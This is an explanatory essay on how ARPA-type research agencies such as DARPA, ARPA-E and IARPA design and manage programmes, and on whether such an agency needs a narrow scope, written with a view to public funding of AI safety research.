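# How broad a mission-driven research agency can be: DARPA, its successors and public AI safety research

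## How an ARPA-type research agency works

An ARPA-type agency is a public research funder that hires technical experts for a few years, gives them budgets and lets them design programmes, choose projects and steer the work towards a practical mission. The name comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which the US government created in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite. It later added "Defense" to its name and became DARPA. The agency funded early work on the internet and stealth aircraft, and its reputation has led other departments and countries to copy it.

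Some agencies modelled on DARPA serve one sector, such as energy or health, while others work across many fields. Whether such an agency has to keep to one sector matters to any government that plans to fund AI safety research, which is technical work to make AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse, and to measure how well they meet those aims. The government could set up an agency for that work alone or give the work to an agency with other interests, and the choice would affect whom the agency could hire and who would use the results.

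The table lists the eight best-known agencies. Most of its entries come from a guide to the ARPA model that IFP, a US think tank, last updated in January 2024. The entry for the homeland security agency comes from *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), a review of the energy agency by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The budgets are good enough for comparing the agencies' sizes but too old to use as current figures. A dash means that IFP gives no budget for that agency.

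| Agency | Founded | Parent body | Budget (fiscal year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA (defence) | 1958 | US Department of Defense | about $4 billion (2023) |
| HSARPA (homeland security) | 2002 | US Department of Homeland Security | $38 million (2007) |
| IARPA (intelligence) | 2006 | US intelligence community | – |
| ARPA-E (energy) | 2007, first funds 2009 | US Department of Energy | $470 million (2023) |
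| SPRIND (Germany) | 2019 | German government | – |
| ARPA-H (health) | 2022 | US Department of Health and Human Services | $1.5 billion (2023) |
| ARPA-I (infrastructure) | 2023 | US Department of Transportation | – |
| ARIA (United Kingdom) | 2023 | UK government | – |

### The four elements

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) identifies four features that DARPA and ARPA-E share: organisational flexibility, bottom-up programme design, discretion in choosing projects, and active management. All four authors had worked on the National Academies' review of ARPA-E, so the paper's and the review's accounts of the model are less independent of each other than they look.

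Organisational flexibility is freedom from rules that bind ordinary government offices. Congress wrote much of ARPA-E's flexibility into law. The National Academies list the main provisions: the agency's director reports directly to the Secretary of Energy, its budget is separate from the rest of the department's, and the director may hire up to 120 scientific, engineering and professional staff without regard to civil service law. The technical experts serve three-year terms, which the director can renew. ARPA-E calls them programme directors and DARPA calls them programme managers, the term used here for both. They have very little hierarchy above them. ARPA-E's fifteen or so managers all report to one deputy director, and DARPA, with roughly a hundred managers in 2018, had only one more layer of management. Both agencies can also write contracts on non-standard terms when the usual ones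 do not fit, which lets a DARPA manager get millions of dollars to a researcher almost overnight.

When programmes are designed from below, the manager picks the technical goal. The agency's leaders do not assign a topic, but they can reject the manager's goal or influence the choice through hiring. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of ARPA-E hiring someone with a background in geology in the hope of a geothermal programme. Managers look for what ARPA-E calls "white space", meaning ideas that researchers have barely explored and gaps left by other funders. The goal is often a number, so that the manager can later hold each project to it.

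The manager then chooses the "performers", the agencies' term for the universities, companies and laboratories they fund. DARPA managers can do this without outside peer review. ARPA-E, which faces more political scrutiny, collects reviews but treats them as advice. Managers also help form teams, for instance by introducing an academic group to a company that might eventually sell the result.

Active management means that the agency keeps control of a project after funding it. A manager can change the project's budget, milestones and deadlines, or stop it. Joshua Elliott, a DARPA programme manager from 2017 to 2023, described an example in the Statecraft interview *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*. One of his programmes had spent $10 million or $12 million over four years on older methods of extracting cause-and-effect knowledge from text. When large language models arrived, he replaced those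 methods with a fine-tuned model, which did as well or better on the first attempt. Under an ordinary grant, the researchers, who had built the old system, would have made that decision. DARPA has not always managed this tightly. In the 1960s and 1990s it tended to fund good people and let them direct their own work.

Azoulay and colleagues suspect that the four features work best together. A manager who funds risky projects against reviewers' advice needs the power to stop the ones that fail, and people able to use that power well may expect freedom in the rest of the job too. This hypothesis is plausible, but Azoulay and colleagues describe these interactions as unexplored for public research programmes. If it is correct, a government cannot copy the short contracts, keep its selection committees and expect the same results.

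### One programme from start to finish

GRIDS (Grid-Scale Rampable Intermittent Dispatchable Storage), one of ARPA-E's earliest programmes, addressed the variability of wind and solar power. The output of a wind or solar plant can change by more than 80% within an hour, and grid operators compensated by keeping other power stations, often fossil-fuelled, running in reserve. Cheap storage could do the same job without the emissions.

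An agency starts a programme by hiring a manager. ARPA-E recruits mainly by word of mouth, through its current and former managers. All 32 managers on whom the National Academies collected data held research doctorates; 34% had worked only in industry, 28% only in universities and the rest in both. Most of those the reviewers contacted said they were attracted partly by the number of projects they could support, about twenty at ARPA-E compared with two or three at even the largest technology or venture capital firm. At DARPA, the biggest part of the job interview is a practice pitch for a programme, though Elliott estimated that nine times out of ten the new manager ends up running a changed version of it or something else entirely. Mark Johnson managed ARPA-E's GRIDS programme.

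The agency then holds a workshop to test an idea on the people who might carry it out or use it. ARPA-E held one on grid storage in Seattle on 4 October 2009, which electricity companies attended (ARPA-E 2009). The participants sorted storage technologies by maturity, from laboratory devices to pumped hydropower, and discussed where the agency's money could make the most difference. Workshops also introduce future applicants to one another.

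The manager then pitches the programme inside the agency. ARPA-E adopted "constructive confrontation" from the chipmaker Intel, a custom in which colleagues attack the technical merits of an idea and nobody takes it personally. Several former managers told the National Academies that the worst response to a first pitch is no objections. The leadership either accepts the idea or sends the manager away to explore further. All this can take 18 months of a 36-month term, so a manager typically creates only one programme. GRIDS moved faster, with ARPA-E issuing its call for proposals on 2 March 2010, five months after the workshop. The money came from the 2009 economic stimulus law, which favoured work that could start quickly.

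The core of the call was a price. Applicants had to show a credible route to storage that cost less than $100 per kilowatt-hour of capacity. ARPA-E's *GRIDS Program Overview* explains the figure. Pumped hydropower, in which surplus electricity pumps water uphill and the water later runs back down through turbines, made up more than 99% of the world's grid storage and cost less than $100 per kilowatt-hour, but it needs suitable terrain. ARPA-E wanted the same economics at any location. It also asked for full power within ten minutes, at least an hour of operation at that power and, as secondary targets, 5,000 charging cycles and 80% efficiency. Together these figures give the cost of putting one kilowatt-hour through the store:

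capital cost ÷ (cycles × efficiency) = $100 ÷ (5,000 × 0.8) = $0.025

ARPA-E expected grid operators to buy in a price range that included two and a half cents, not counting the electricity itself or maintenance. The standard lead–acid battery was far from meeting this goal. It cost $400 to $600 per kilowatt-hour, according to Physics Today, and could not last for the thousands of cycles required.

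ARPA-E set a price target for grid storage and let applicants choose the method. Johnson (2010), in *Gridscale Rampable Intermittent Dispatchable Storage (GRIDS) Program*, called the programme "technology agnostic" and listed batteries, flywheels, compressed air and superconducting magnets among the candidates. The call ruled out pilot plants with little technical risk and small improvements to existing products. It sought out white space by expressly inviting designs that another office of the same department had considered too risky for its own demonstration projects.

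Selection for GRIDS took about four months. ARPA-E's *Funding Opportunity Announcement for DE-FOA-0000290* (2010) offered awards of $500,000 to $10 million over at most three years and set a deadline of 3 April for short concept papers. Applicants learned by 23 April whether the agency encouraged a full application, and had until 24 May to write one. In June they received the reviewers' comments and had a few days to answer them in two pages. ARPA-E announced the winners in July, together with those of two sister programmes. The American Ceramic Society reported that, across the three programmes, 529 concept papers led to 164 invitations and 43 funded projects, a success rate of about 8%. Twelve of the funded projects were in GRIDS.

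Managers at ARPA-E often depart from reviewers' scores when they choose projects. Consultants to the National Academies used the agency's records up to the end of 2015 to work out which projects would have won if it had ranked applications by average score and funded from the top until the money ran out. Of the projects ARPA-E actually funded, 49% would have missed the cut, and the share in individual programmes ran from about 30% to 91%. Between two applications with the same average score, managers were more likely to pick the one on which reviewers disagreed. Managers therefore have real discretion, but it is much harder to tell whether they use it well. There was no sign that the low-scoring choices turned out worse, though too few projects had finished for a proper statistical comparison.

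Once the work starts, the performers report every quarter and the manager rates each project green, yellow or red. A red rating means the project has missed a major milestone and may not recover. Across ARPA-E, 55% of the quarterly ratings were green, 38% yellow and 7% red. For GRIDS, the agency also promised demanding "go/no-go" tests and had lined up outside partners to check the prototypes.

ARPA-E rarely terminated projects, although termination is the part of the model that gets the most attention. The National Academies counted 25 early endings among 440 projects, under 6%. Expansion was more common, since the average project gained $200,000 and half a year. At least 45% had a milestone added or deleted. Day-to-day active management therefore seems to involve constantly renegotiating projects more than ending them, although the threat of termination may well make the renegotiation more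 serious. Because managers serve short terms, 70% of projects changed manager at least once. The consultants found no harm from these changes, but they judged this by the agency's own ratings and terminations, which is not a very independent test.

ARPA-E kept the $100 target after the competition ended. Azoulay and colleagues write that it became the industry's informal benchmark, but they cite only one trade-press article about one battery company. IEEE Spectrum's *Arpa-E's $85 Million Plan to Build a Battery* reports that the agency's later battery research had the same goals for price, cycle life and efficiency. It also names eight grid-storage technologies that the agency considered very promising or well on the way to wide use. When ARPA-E was five years old, four of the groups it was funding in this area had given rise to companies.

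### Peer review, and funding people

Most public research money is awarded differently. A researcher proposes a project, a panel of specialists scores it, and the funder pays for the proposals with the highest average scores, then largely leaves the researchers alone. Averaging tends to favour proposals that nobody dislikes. One randomised experiment cited by the National Academies found that evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to those close to their own expertise. That is a serious defect for an agency meant to find what others have missed.

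Reviewers' scores do help predict a project's results, however. In a study of grants from the US National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, projects with a score one standard deviation worse produced 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-on patents. ARPA-E's compromise of reading the reviews and then deciding seems sensible given both findings. Some of its managers say they learn more from the comments than from the scores.

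A funder can also back people and let them choose their own projects, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, does. Pierre Azoulay and two other economists found in 2011 that the institute's researchers published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists whose government grants tied them to aims set in advance. If freedom helps researchers that much, active management, such as quarterly reviews, should hurt their work.

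Azoulay and colleagues argue that in an ARPA-type agency the programme manager does the exploring, takes the risks and changes course, while the research groups it funds give up some freedom so that many of them can work towards one goal. They add that the model suits only certain problems, chiefly those with a measurable goal and a young technology. Some evidence supports them, since ARPA-E's awards led to more patents than similar awards from other parts of the Department of Energy, and to at least as many publications. But patents and papers are a poor measure of an agency justified by rare, very large successes, and nobody has tested the model side by side with researcher-led funding on the same problem.

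The drawback of this arrangement is that it depends on a small number of people. A weak programme manager can waste an entire programme and leave before anyone knows, whereas a weak reviewer on a panel of five does limited damage. Managers answer to the agency's director, who answers to Congress, but a manager's next job does not necessarily depend on how the programme turned out. The remaining check is the manager's reputation among researchers in the field, who see at close hand whether the manager chose well. The agency needs these researchers to be willing to share unpublished ideas for its next programme.

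## What "scope" means: mission, user, sector and field

The "scope" of a research agency can mean how many missions, users, sectors or fields it has. An agency can keep to one sector and still work across many fields, as ARPA-E does by staying within energy while running programmes in materials science and many other fields. An argument for limiting one of these four numbers may not apply to the others.

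### Four things to count

A mission is the practical outcome that an agency exists to bring about. Missions are hard to count because lawmakers can put several aims under one heading. According to Azoulay and colleagues' summary of the law, Congress told ARPA-E to improve energy security by reducing energy imports, reducing greenhouse gas emissions and raising energy efficiency throughout the economy. These aims usually agree, but they would conflict over a process for turning American coal into motor fuel, which would reduce imports and raise emissions. A usable rule is that an agency has one mission if its leaders can rank any two programmes by how much each would contribute to the same outcome. ARPA-E passes this test for all but a few pairs of programmes.

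A user is an organisation that would adopt the results, and it is also a customer if it pays for them. DARPA's main user is the US military. ARPA-E is part of the Department of Energy, but the department does not buy grid batteries, so the agency's users are electricity companies and manufacturers, which may not want what it produces. Scholars disagree about how much of DARPA's success comes from having one large customer.

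A sector is a part of the economy or government with its own firms, rules and buyers, which largely determine what happens to a prototype after the research ends. A new heart drug and a new grid battery face different regulators, investors and established competitors, even if the same chemist worked on both.

A field is a body of technical knowledge. Two problems belong to the same field if an expert on one can judge a proposal on the other, which is roughly what a programme manager has to do. The number of fields depends on how finely one divides knowledge, but even one programme can span many. When DARPA announced a programme to build a brain implant, in *Bridging the Bio-Electronic Divide* (2016), it expected to need breakthroughs in neuroscience, synthetic biology, low-power electronics, photonics, the packaging and manufacture of medical devices, systems engineering and clinical testing.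 It also wanted new mathematics for translating between electronic signals and those of the brain.

The table applies the four counts to two real agencies and two typical kinds of funder.

| Agency | Missions | Users | Sectors | Fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | one | one main user, the US military | defence | many |
| ARPA-E | one, with three legal aims | many companies | energy | many |
| A particle physics funder | no practical mission | none | none | one |
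| A general innovation agency | several, or none fixed | many | none fixed | many |

DARPA and ARPA-E differ mainly in their users. A particle physics funder has a single field and a close community of researchers, but no organisation is waiting to adopt their findings. A general innovation agency is like ARPA-E in its number of fields and users, but it has no sector whose rules its staff could learn once and apply to every programme.

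The number of missions, users, sectors and fields an agency has can also change over time. In 1987, 14 American chip companies formed Sematech, a non-profit venture to improve semiconductor manufacturing. The federal government matched their money with $100 million a year for five years, sent through DARPA. The immediate users of that work were chipmakers, although DARPA's mission was still national security.

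Users and sectors are the hardest pair to separate because a sector is partly defined by its buyers. But the military buys fuel, medicines and computers, so an agency with one user can work in several sectors. One example is DARPA's work on neurotechnology, which includes brain-controlled artificial arms and implants that aid memory. Codon's *DARPA Neurotechnology*, a survey based on a list of projects its two writers compiled themselves, counts at least 40 programmes in 24 years, on which DARPA spent more than a billion dollars. Some of the science was excellent, but the survey found almost nothing that troops or veterans now use widely. It attributes DARPA's persistence to institutional momentum and a few influential managers, since eight people led most of the programmes and some rose to senior posts. The list is incomplete because DARPA does not keep a full public record, so the survey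 may have missed some successes. Still, an agency with a single, wealthy user can fund a field for decades without that user adopting much of the work.

### Which problems suit the model

Azoulay and colleagues argue that a research problem suits an ARPA-type agency only if it has a mission with measurable goals, involves a technology at an early stage of improvement, and faces obstacles that keep private firms from completing the work.

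Programme managers need measurable goals because they start from a technology they want and reason backwards to the research it requires, a method that the innovation scholar William Bonvillian calls "right-to-left". A manager who cannot define success in numbers has no milestones to set and no clear grounds for stopping a project. Azoulay and colleagues therefore exclude research with no practical end in view, such as particle physics. They also exclude funders of basic research in general, because such work is often hard to break into goals that can be tracked.

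The condition about early technology rests on the S-curve, an idea that they take from the consultant Richard Foster, who described it in 1986. If one plots a technology's performance against the total research effort spent on it, the line tends to look like a stretched letter S. Early effort brings little improvement, then performance climbs steeply, and finally it levels off as the technology nears its limit. A radical breakthrough starts a new curve. Azoulay and colleagues give no equation, but the logistic function is the simplest one with this shape:

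P = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(E − E₀)))

Here P is performance, E is the total effort so far, L is the limit, k sets how steep the climb is, and E₀ is the effort at which performance reaches half the limit. The improvement from one more small unit of effort is then:

k × P × (1 − P ÷ L)

The gain is largest when performance is half its limit, where it equals 0.25 × k × L. At 5% or 95% of the limit, it is 0.0475 × k × L, about a fifth as much. An investor who looked only at next year's improvement would find a very young technology and a very old one equally unattractive, although nearly all the progress of the young one still lies ahead. Azoulay and colleagues think the ARPA model works best at this early stage, when the technology exists but few people have explored it. ARPA-E's refusal to fund small improvements in grid storage fits this view.

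The S-curve's weakness as a guide is that nobody knows the limit in advance. A technology about to improve quickly looks much like one that will never improve, and the only way to find out which it is is to keep working on it. This is a reason to have a manager who funds several approaches at once and moves money as results come in. An agency can also claim that almost any neglected idea is at the start of a curve.

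The last condition concerns what happens outside the laboratory. Governments usually justify research funding on the grounds that firms invest too little because they cannot capture all the benefits of an invention. Azoulay and colleagues add that this underinvestment can continue long after the early research. A new energy technology often needs a lot of capital for demonstration plants and has to compete with established suppliers as soon as it reaches the market. They contrast this with drugs, where a small company typically takes a compound through early trials and is then bought by a more established one. Defence has its own obstacles, such as secrecy rules that may stop a firm from selling the same product elsewhere.

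However, a sector can contain both easy and difficult routes to market. The brain implants that DARPA funded belong to health, as drugs do, but by Codon's account they faced obstacles more like those in energy. Dong Song, who worked on the memory implant, told Codon that the conditions such devices treat are often too rare to support a company. His team had used temporary electrodes that surgeons remove after two weeks, so a product would have needed new electrodes. He also said that DARPA leaves once a technology matures. An agency therefore has to look for obstacles problem by problem rather than rely on a sector's general reputation.

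These conditions apply to individual problems, so an agency could in principle work on a hundred problems that each meet them, across many users, sectors and fields. An argument for narrow scope therefore needs another basis, such as the difficulty of judging whether so many different problems meet the conditions.

### The BRAIN Initiative as a counterexample

Azoulay and colleagues cite the BRAIN Initiative to show that a specific challenge is not enough. President Obama launched the initiative in April 2013 to speed up the development of tools for observing the brain at work. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) led it, and the National Science Foundation and DARPA took part from the start. IARPA and the Food and Drug Administration joined later, as Vence reported in *$300M Boost for BRAIN*. NIH describes the aim as "revolutionizing our understanding of the human brain". Azoulay and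 colleagues argue that nobody can practically measure how well scientists understand the brain, so the initiative may be a poor fit for the model.

NIH's share of the work largely supports them. Neuroscientists wrote NIH's ten-year plan in 2014 and set seven goals, with deliverables and milestones for each. But they did not expect researchers to reach every milestone on time, and they asked future leaders to judge projects by their "overall scientific momentum". The most important outcome they hoped for was a comprehensive account of how the brain produces mental life, which has no obvious unit of measurement. Five years later, NIH's *The Brain Research through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies (BRAIN) Initiative 2.0* (2019) presented a second group's review of progress. Its summary gave verdicts in words, calling the work on cell types "faster than anticipated" and the work on recording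 brain activity "good", and a programme manager could hardly stop a project on that basis.

NIH also left the choice of projects to researchers. Members of the planning group wrote that discoveries would be made by small teams in hundreds of laboratories, "not by a central planning committee" (Jorgenson, Newsome and colleagues (2015), in *The BRAIN Initiative*). NIH staff later reviewed the part of the initiative that studies brain circuits, on which NIH had spent about $1 billion in ten years (Bader, Bingham and colleagues (2025), in *The NIH BRAIN Initiative’s Impacts in Systems and Computational Neuroscience, 2014-2023*). They report that researchers proposed the topics and peer reviewers chose among them. The NIH staff judged the results mainly by publications and citations. The typical paper drew between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many citations as the norm for its topic and year, depending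 on the type of award. The journal eLife called the evidence of impact incomplete because the review had no comparison group of other grants. Citations also measure other scientists' interest in a subject, which can be high before they understand it.

But NIH's grants were only part of the initiative, and ARPA-type agencies ran some of the rest. DARPA invested more than $200 million between 2014 and 2016, by Codon's count. Its brain implant programme had targets as hard as any in energy storage. The device had to be no larger than one cubic centimetre and communicate individually with up to a million neurons. Implants approved for human use at the time had about 100 channels, each mixing signals from tens of thousands of cells. DARPA planned to spend up to $65 million on the programme over four years.

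IARPA's contribution also led to a result that is easy to count, a detailed map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain. Its programme on cortical networks began the work, NIH and others later supported it, and an international team published the map in April 2025. The researchers reconstructed about 120,000 brain cells, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception* (2025). NIH's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* reports that IARPA also hoped to apply the brain's way of computing to machine learning, but a count of reconstructed cells cannot show whether that worked.

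The objection therefore applies to the initiative's overall aim and to most of what NIH did, but not to the attempts to build particular tools. Neuroscience can supply measurable goals. Azoulay and colleagues would also exclude DARPA if they applied their standard to its slogan, since nobody can count the surprises that an agency has prevented. Erica Fuchs, one of the four, makes much the same point in her slides, which list preventing surprise among the aims that ordinary innovation measures do not suit (Fuchs, in *ARPA*). A mission needs parts that people can measure and a way to tell whether those parts add up to the outcome. The military can test whether an aircraft evades radar and decide whether to buy it, but a laboratory could record from a million neurons and still have no agreed way to say how much closer it was to understanding the brain.

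Rezaei and Yao (2025) also provide some evidence on the obstacles facing private firms. In *Venture Capital Response to Government-Funded Basic Science*, they used the initiative's launch as a natural experiment, comparing changes in funding for neurotechnology start-ups with changes for other start-ups. The initiative made neurotechnology firms more likely to receive venture capital, in larger rounds and at higher valuations, apparently because it reduced technical uncertainty. This suggests that investors had been holding back, which is a condition Azoulay and colleagues set for problems that suit the model. The result also counts against the idea that such problems need an ARPA-type agency, because NIH, which led the initiative, relied heavily on projects that researchers had proposed themselves.

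### A climate agency and a quantum computing agency

The four counts are easy to apply to DARPA but harder to apply to an agency whose mission spans several sectors. An agency created to reduce greenhouse gas emissions, like the ARPA-C that President Biden proposed, would work on power stations, farms and vehicles. It would have one mission, at least three sectors, many users and more fields than ARPA-E.

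Such an agency would have an unusually measurable mission. Its leaders could compare a cattle feed that reduces methane with a cheaper battery by estimating the warming each would avoid per dollar. They would first have to decide how many years of warming to count, because methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide but breaks down sooner. They could then rank programmes across all three sectors on one scale, which DARPA cannot do for stealth aircraft and computer networks.

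The agency would have difficulty getting its results adopted. An electricity company with a few large plants and a regulator that sets its prices makes decisions very differently from a livestock farmer, who may gain nothing from lower emissions unless somebody pays for them. A manager who had learned how to sell storage to electricity companies would have to start again when selling cattle feed to farmers. The single mission would help the agency choose programmes but do little to get their results adopted. ARPA-E already has a mild version of this problem, because its work on efficiency "throughout the economy" covers buildings, factories and transport.

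A quantum computing agency would be defined by a technology. Quantum computers use the physics of very small systems to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary computers could. The agency would probably span several fields if the test is whether one expert can judge another's proposal, because building the machine takes physicists, specialists in extreme cooling, chip designers, mathematicians who work on error correction, and programmers. Potential users of the machine also work in several sectors, including drug companies that want to model molecules and intelligence agencies that want to break codes.

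Whether the agency has a mission depends on how its founders write the charter. "Build a quantum computer with fewer than one error in a billion operations" is measurable, and a manager could work backwards from it, but it describes a machine rather than a purpose. If the purpose is to design better drugs and an ordinary computer turns out to do that just as well, patients are no worse off, but the agency has no reason to exist. An agency whose mission was to design better drugs could drop the quantum approach and continue, much as Joshua Elliott replaced his DARPA programme's older methods with a language model.

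The S-curve also poses a risk for a technology agency, which stays with one technology as it matures. Quantum computing, for example, would suit the ARPA model well in its early years but badly after a long period of success, because the remaining work would be steady improvements that companies could pay for. The government would then have to close a successful agency or let it do ordinary industrial research. DARPA and ARPA-E avoid this choice by starting programmes in new fields when old ones mature, so their breadth is partly a way to keep working on young technologies.

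The two cases show that the phrase "one sector or many fields" combines separate claims. If an ARPA-type agency needs a single field, DARPA should not have worked. If it needs a single user, ARPA-E's results should reach companies less often than DARPA's reach the military, after allowing for the agencies' different ages and budgets. If it needs a single sector, agencies that work in one should get more of their results into use than comparable agencies that work in several. If it needs a single mission, an agency with several should struggle to choose between programmes, however good its managers are. We therefore need to check the agencies' records to see which of the four, if any, has to be single.

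## Many fields under one mission: DARPA and IARPA

DARPA's first main job was space research. Many people blamed the shock of Sputnik on rivalry between the American armed services, so in February 1958 President Eisenhower's government set up the agency outside all of them and put it in charge of space activities until NASA, the civilian space agency, was ready. By 1960 the government had moved the agency's civilian programmes to NASA and its military space programmes to the individual services. The agency was still instructed to prevent technological surprises, but no longer had a specific field of research.

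### How DARPA spread across fields

ARPA then moved into missile defence, the detection of nuclear tests, rocket propellants and materials, as Erica Fuchs described in a 2010 study that Bonvillian, Van Atta and Windham reprinted in *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* (2019). It looked for military ideas that nobody else in the country would or could develop, took them as far as a proof of concept and then tried to pass them to a user. Going further was risky because work that looked too much like building a finished weapon intruded on the role of one of the military services. This gave ARPA a reason to stay with early research and to change subject when a technology matured.

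Jack Ruina, an electrical engineering professor who became director in 1961, valued scientific merit above immediate military relevance. He left the research to his office directors and programme managers and used budget rules that let them carry money over from one year to the next. Some of the work had no foreseeable military application. Joshua Elliott told Statecraft that in 1968 Douglas Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute used ARPA money to demonstrate a computer mouse, word processing and a document that two people edited together over a video link. Computers at the time usually took instructions from punched cards.

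The Vietnam War made this freedom harder to defend. In November 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1970, which barred the military from funding research that had no direct link to a specific military function or operation. Congress loosened the wording a year later to require only a potential link, but according to Fuchs the amendment had a lasting effect, and defence funders continued to favour research that would produce results sooner. ARPA added "Defense" to its name in 1972. George Heilmeier, who became director in 1975, reviewed each of the agency's orders to make sure it had concrete deliverables and milestones.

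In the 1980s the main worry was Japan, and by the end of the decade American chipmakers planned to buy most of their manufacturing equipment from Japanese suppliers. Since the late 1970s DARPA had been paying for "silicon foundries", which made experimental chips for designers who had no factory. Congress funded Sematech through DARPA on the grounds that the armed forces depended on American chips. That argument was reasonable, but a similar one could justify funding steel or machine tools, so a defence mission can be very broad if Congress wants it to be.

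DARPA moved further from the military after the Cold War. It supported technologies with both civilian and military uses, added basic biology to its budget for the first time and briefly dropped "Defense" from its name. Tony Tether, who became director in June 2001, reversed the trend. The overall budget held steady, but the universities' share fell by nearly half, according to a figure that comes partly from computing researchers who were protesting the loss. Projects now had to pass a go/no-go test, typically after six to nine months. DARPA classified more of its research and placed more restrictions on foreign citizens, and many of its calls for proposals required universities and start-ups to join teams with large established companies.

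DARPA worked in many fields throughout these changes. Its directors disagreed mainly about how soon the armed forces should be able to use the results, with Ruina the most willing to wait and Heilmeier and Tether the least. A director can therefore shorten an agency's time horizon without giving up any fields. The computing researchers who declared the old DARPA dead were complaining about the shorter horizon and about who got the money.

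Whatever the field, a manager who wanted to win support for a programme inside DARPA had to describe how it would eventually benefit the armed forces, and this shared purpose connected the agency's work. Senior officers work in DARPA's building to tell managers what the services need, and managers visit military bases throughout the year. For basic research, however, the promised benefit could be very distant. Elliott valued the clear mission but admitted that the meaning of "national security" can "creep quite a lot".

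### Offices, temporary staff and a common set of questions

DARPA groups its programme managers into technical offices, each with a director and a broad area of technology. Its Defense Sciences Office dates from 1980. The Microsystems Technology Office dates from 1992 and was called the Electronics Technology Office until April 1999. DARPA opened a computing office in 1962, and after several splits and mergers its work passed to the Information Innovation Office, where Elliott ran his programmes.

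DARPA can enter a new field without creating a new office. Its first basic biology programmes began in the 1990s inside existing offices. It opened a Biological Technologies Office only in 2014, starting with programmes from the Defense Sciences and Microsystems offices. DARPA can try out a field cheaply with one manager and one programme, and put off reorganising until the field has grown.

Staff turnover is supposed to let the agency leave a field without anyone having to close it down. Managers stay only a few years, so each field regularly needs somebody new to argue for it. If nobody does, its programmes finish and the money goes elsewhere. This does not always work. According to Codon, a few influential managers helped keep DARPA's neurotechnology research going for more than two decades.

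A director who has to choose between a biology programme and a microelectronics programme is unlikely to be an expert in both. Heilmeier's solution was to make every proposal answer the same short list of questions, which DARPA and IARPA still use. Jason Matheny, who directed IARPA from 2015 to 2018, gave a version of the list in Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future*. The manager has to explain:

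- what the programme is trying to do;
- how people do it today, and the limits of current practice;
- what is new in the approach, and why it should succeed;
- who would care, and what difference success would make;
- what the risks are;
- how much it will cost and how long it will take;
- what "midterm and final exams" will check for success.

These questions suit almost any subject, so a small leadership can use them to compare programmes across a broad agency. Matheny pointed out, however, that none of them covers whether somebody else would do the work anyway, and he said that the agencies tend not to check other funders' plans rigorously. This gap probably matters more in a broad agency than in a focused one, whose leaders are more likely to know the other funders in their field.

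Some individual programmes span several fields. Elliott had a doctorate in theoretical particle physics and had never taken a computer science class, yet he ran several programmes on AI. One of them, Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams, aimed to build software that could work out what members of a small team believed and wanted, then coach them. Some of the researchers built the AI and others studied the psychology of teams. A separate group designed the experiments, built a virtual game to run them in, planned the software connections between everyone's work and evaluated the results. Without this group, the psychologists and computer scientists could each have produced good research that did not fit together.

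This kind of programme takes a lot of coordination. Elliott described working-group calls five times a week and meetings of up to 200 people every six months. He also said he took longer than he would have liked to learn that a programme has to work as a social organism as well as a technical plan. This is presumably harder when researchers come from distant fields, because they start with different methods and different ideas of what counts as a result.

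### What the combination of fields contributed to stealth

Stealth aircraft, which are very difficult to detect by radar, needed several fields at once. A radar sends out a pulse and picks up the echo. The pulse spreads out on its way to the aircraft and the echo spreads out again on its way back, so the strength of the returning signal falls with the fourth power of the distance. The greatest range at which a particular radar can detect an aircraft is therefore:

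R = c × σ^(1/4)

Here σ is the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects the pulse, and c is a constant that depends on the radar. Designers have to cut the cross-section by a factor of 16 to halve the range, and by a factor of 10,000 to reduce the range to a tenth. Modest improvements were therefore almost useless. Coatings that absorb radar waves could not do enough by themselves, so the aircraft needed a different shape.

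DARPA paid aircraft companies to work on the problem in the mid-1970s. Lockheed engineers used a theory of how waves scatter off edges, published in the 1960s by the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev, to write a program that calculated the reflection from a whole aircraft. The program could handle only flat panels, so the design was made up of facets.

The resulting shape was so unstable that no pilot could have flown it unaided. Matheny used stealth as his example of a suitable problem for an ARPA-type agency because the models predicted a much smaller radar echo but produced designs that nobody knew how to fly. Lockheed adapted an electronic control system from the Air Force's F-16 fighter to continuously correct the aircraft's movements. The test aircraft, Have Blue, first flew in December 1977, and the Air Force later bought the F-117.

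The project needed the scattering theory, the computing and the flight controls, but they were combined within a single programme, and largely within a single company. An agency that funded only military aircraft could have sponsored it, because its managers would have turned to the same fields to solve the problem. DARPA also didn't originate the theory, which came from a Soviet publication, or the control system, which came from the Air Force. The case is good evidence for letting a programme draw on whatever fields it needs, but much weaker evidence that an agency gains by running programmes on unrelated problems.

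### How programme managers connect researchers

Broad agencies might also gain from managers who know what people in separate laboratories are doing. To study this, Fuchs interviewed about fifty DARPA managers, academics and industry researchers between September 2006 and October 2008. She asked about four technologies for improving computer chips, two from the 1990s and two from Tether's period, and checked publication and patent records to see which scientists had worked together.

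One manager told her how he came to fund silicon–germanium, a material for faster chips. Eugene Fitzgerald, who founded the company AmberWave, had shown him that it was possible. Jason Woo of the University of California, Los Angeles, then showed him a two-point graph of how one of the material's electrical properties changed with the share of germanium. The manager said two dots did not make a programme and asked for a third. Woo faxed him a chart the next day, and the manager gave him a small amount of money. The manager also called Bernard Meyerson at IBM, learned that IBM was looking at the same effect, and gave him about $2 million.

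At first the manager may have been the only person who knew about all three efforts. DARPA then required the researchers it funded to present their work to one another at workshops, which brought Fitzgerald and Meyerson together. The two never shared a paper or a patent, so anyone who measured collaboration by publications would have missed the connection. The same manager also paid IBM and Lincoln Laboratory to develop competing versions of another chip material.

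Under Tether, managers focused more on companies. They put academics and start-ups into teams with established suppliers and held invitation-only workshops where competitors shared information. Fuchs concludes that the managers still connected people and lent credibility to new technologies, even though the director had changed who took part and for what purpose. She thinks people who try to replicate DARPA by copying its structure overlook these informal habits.

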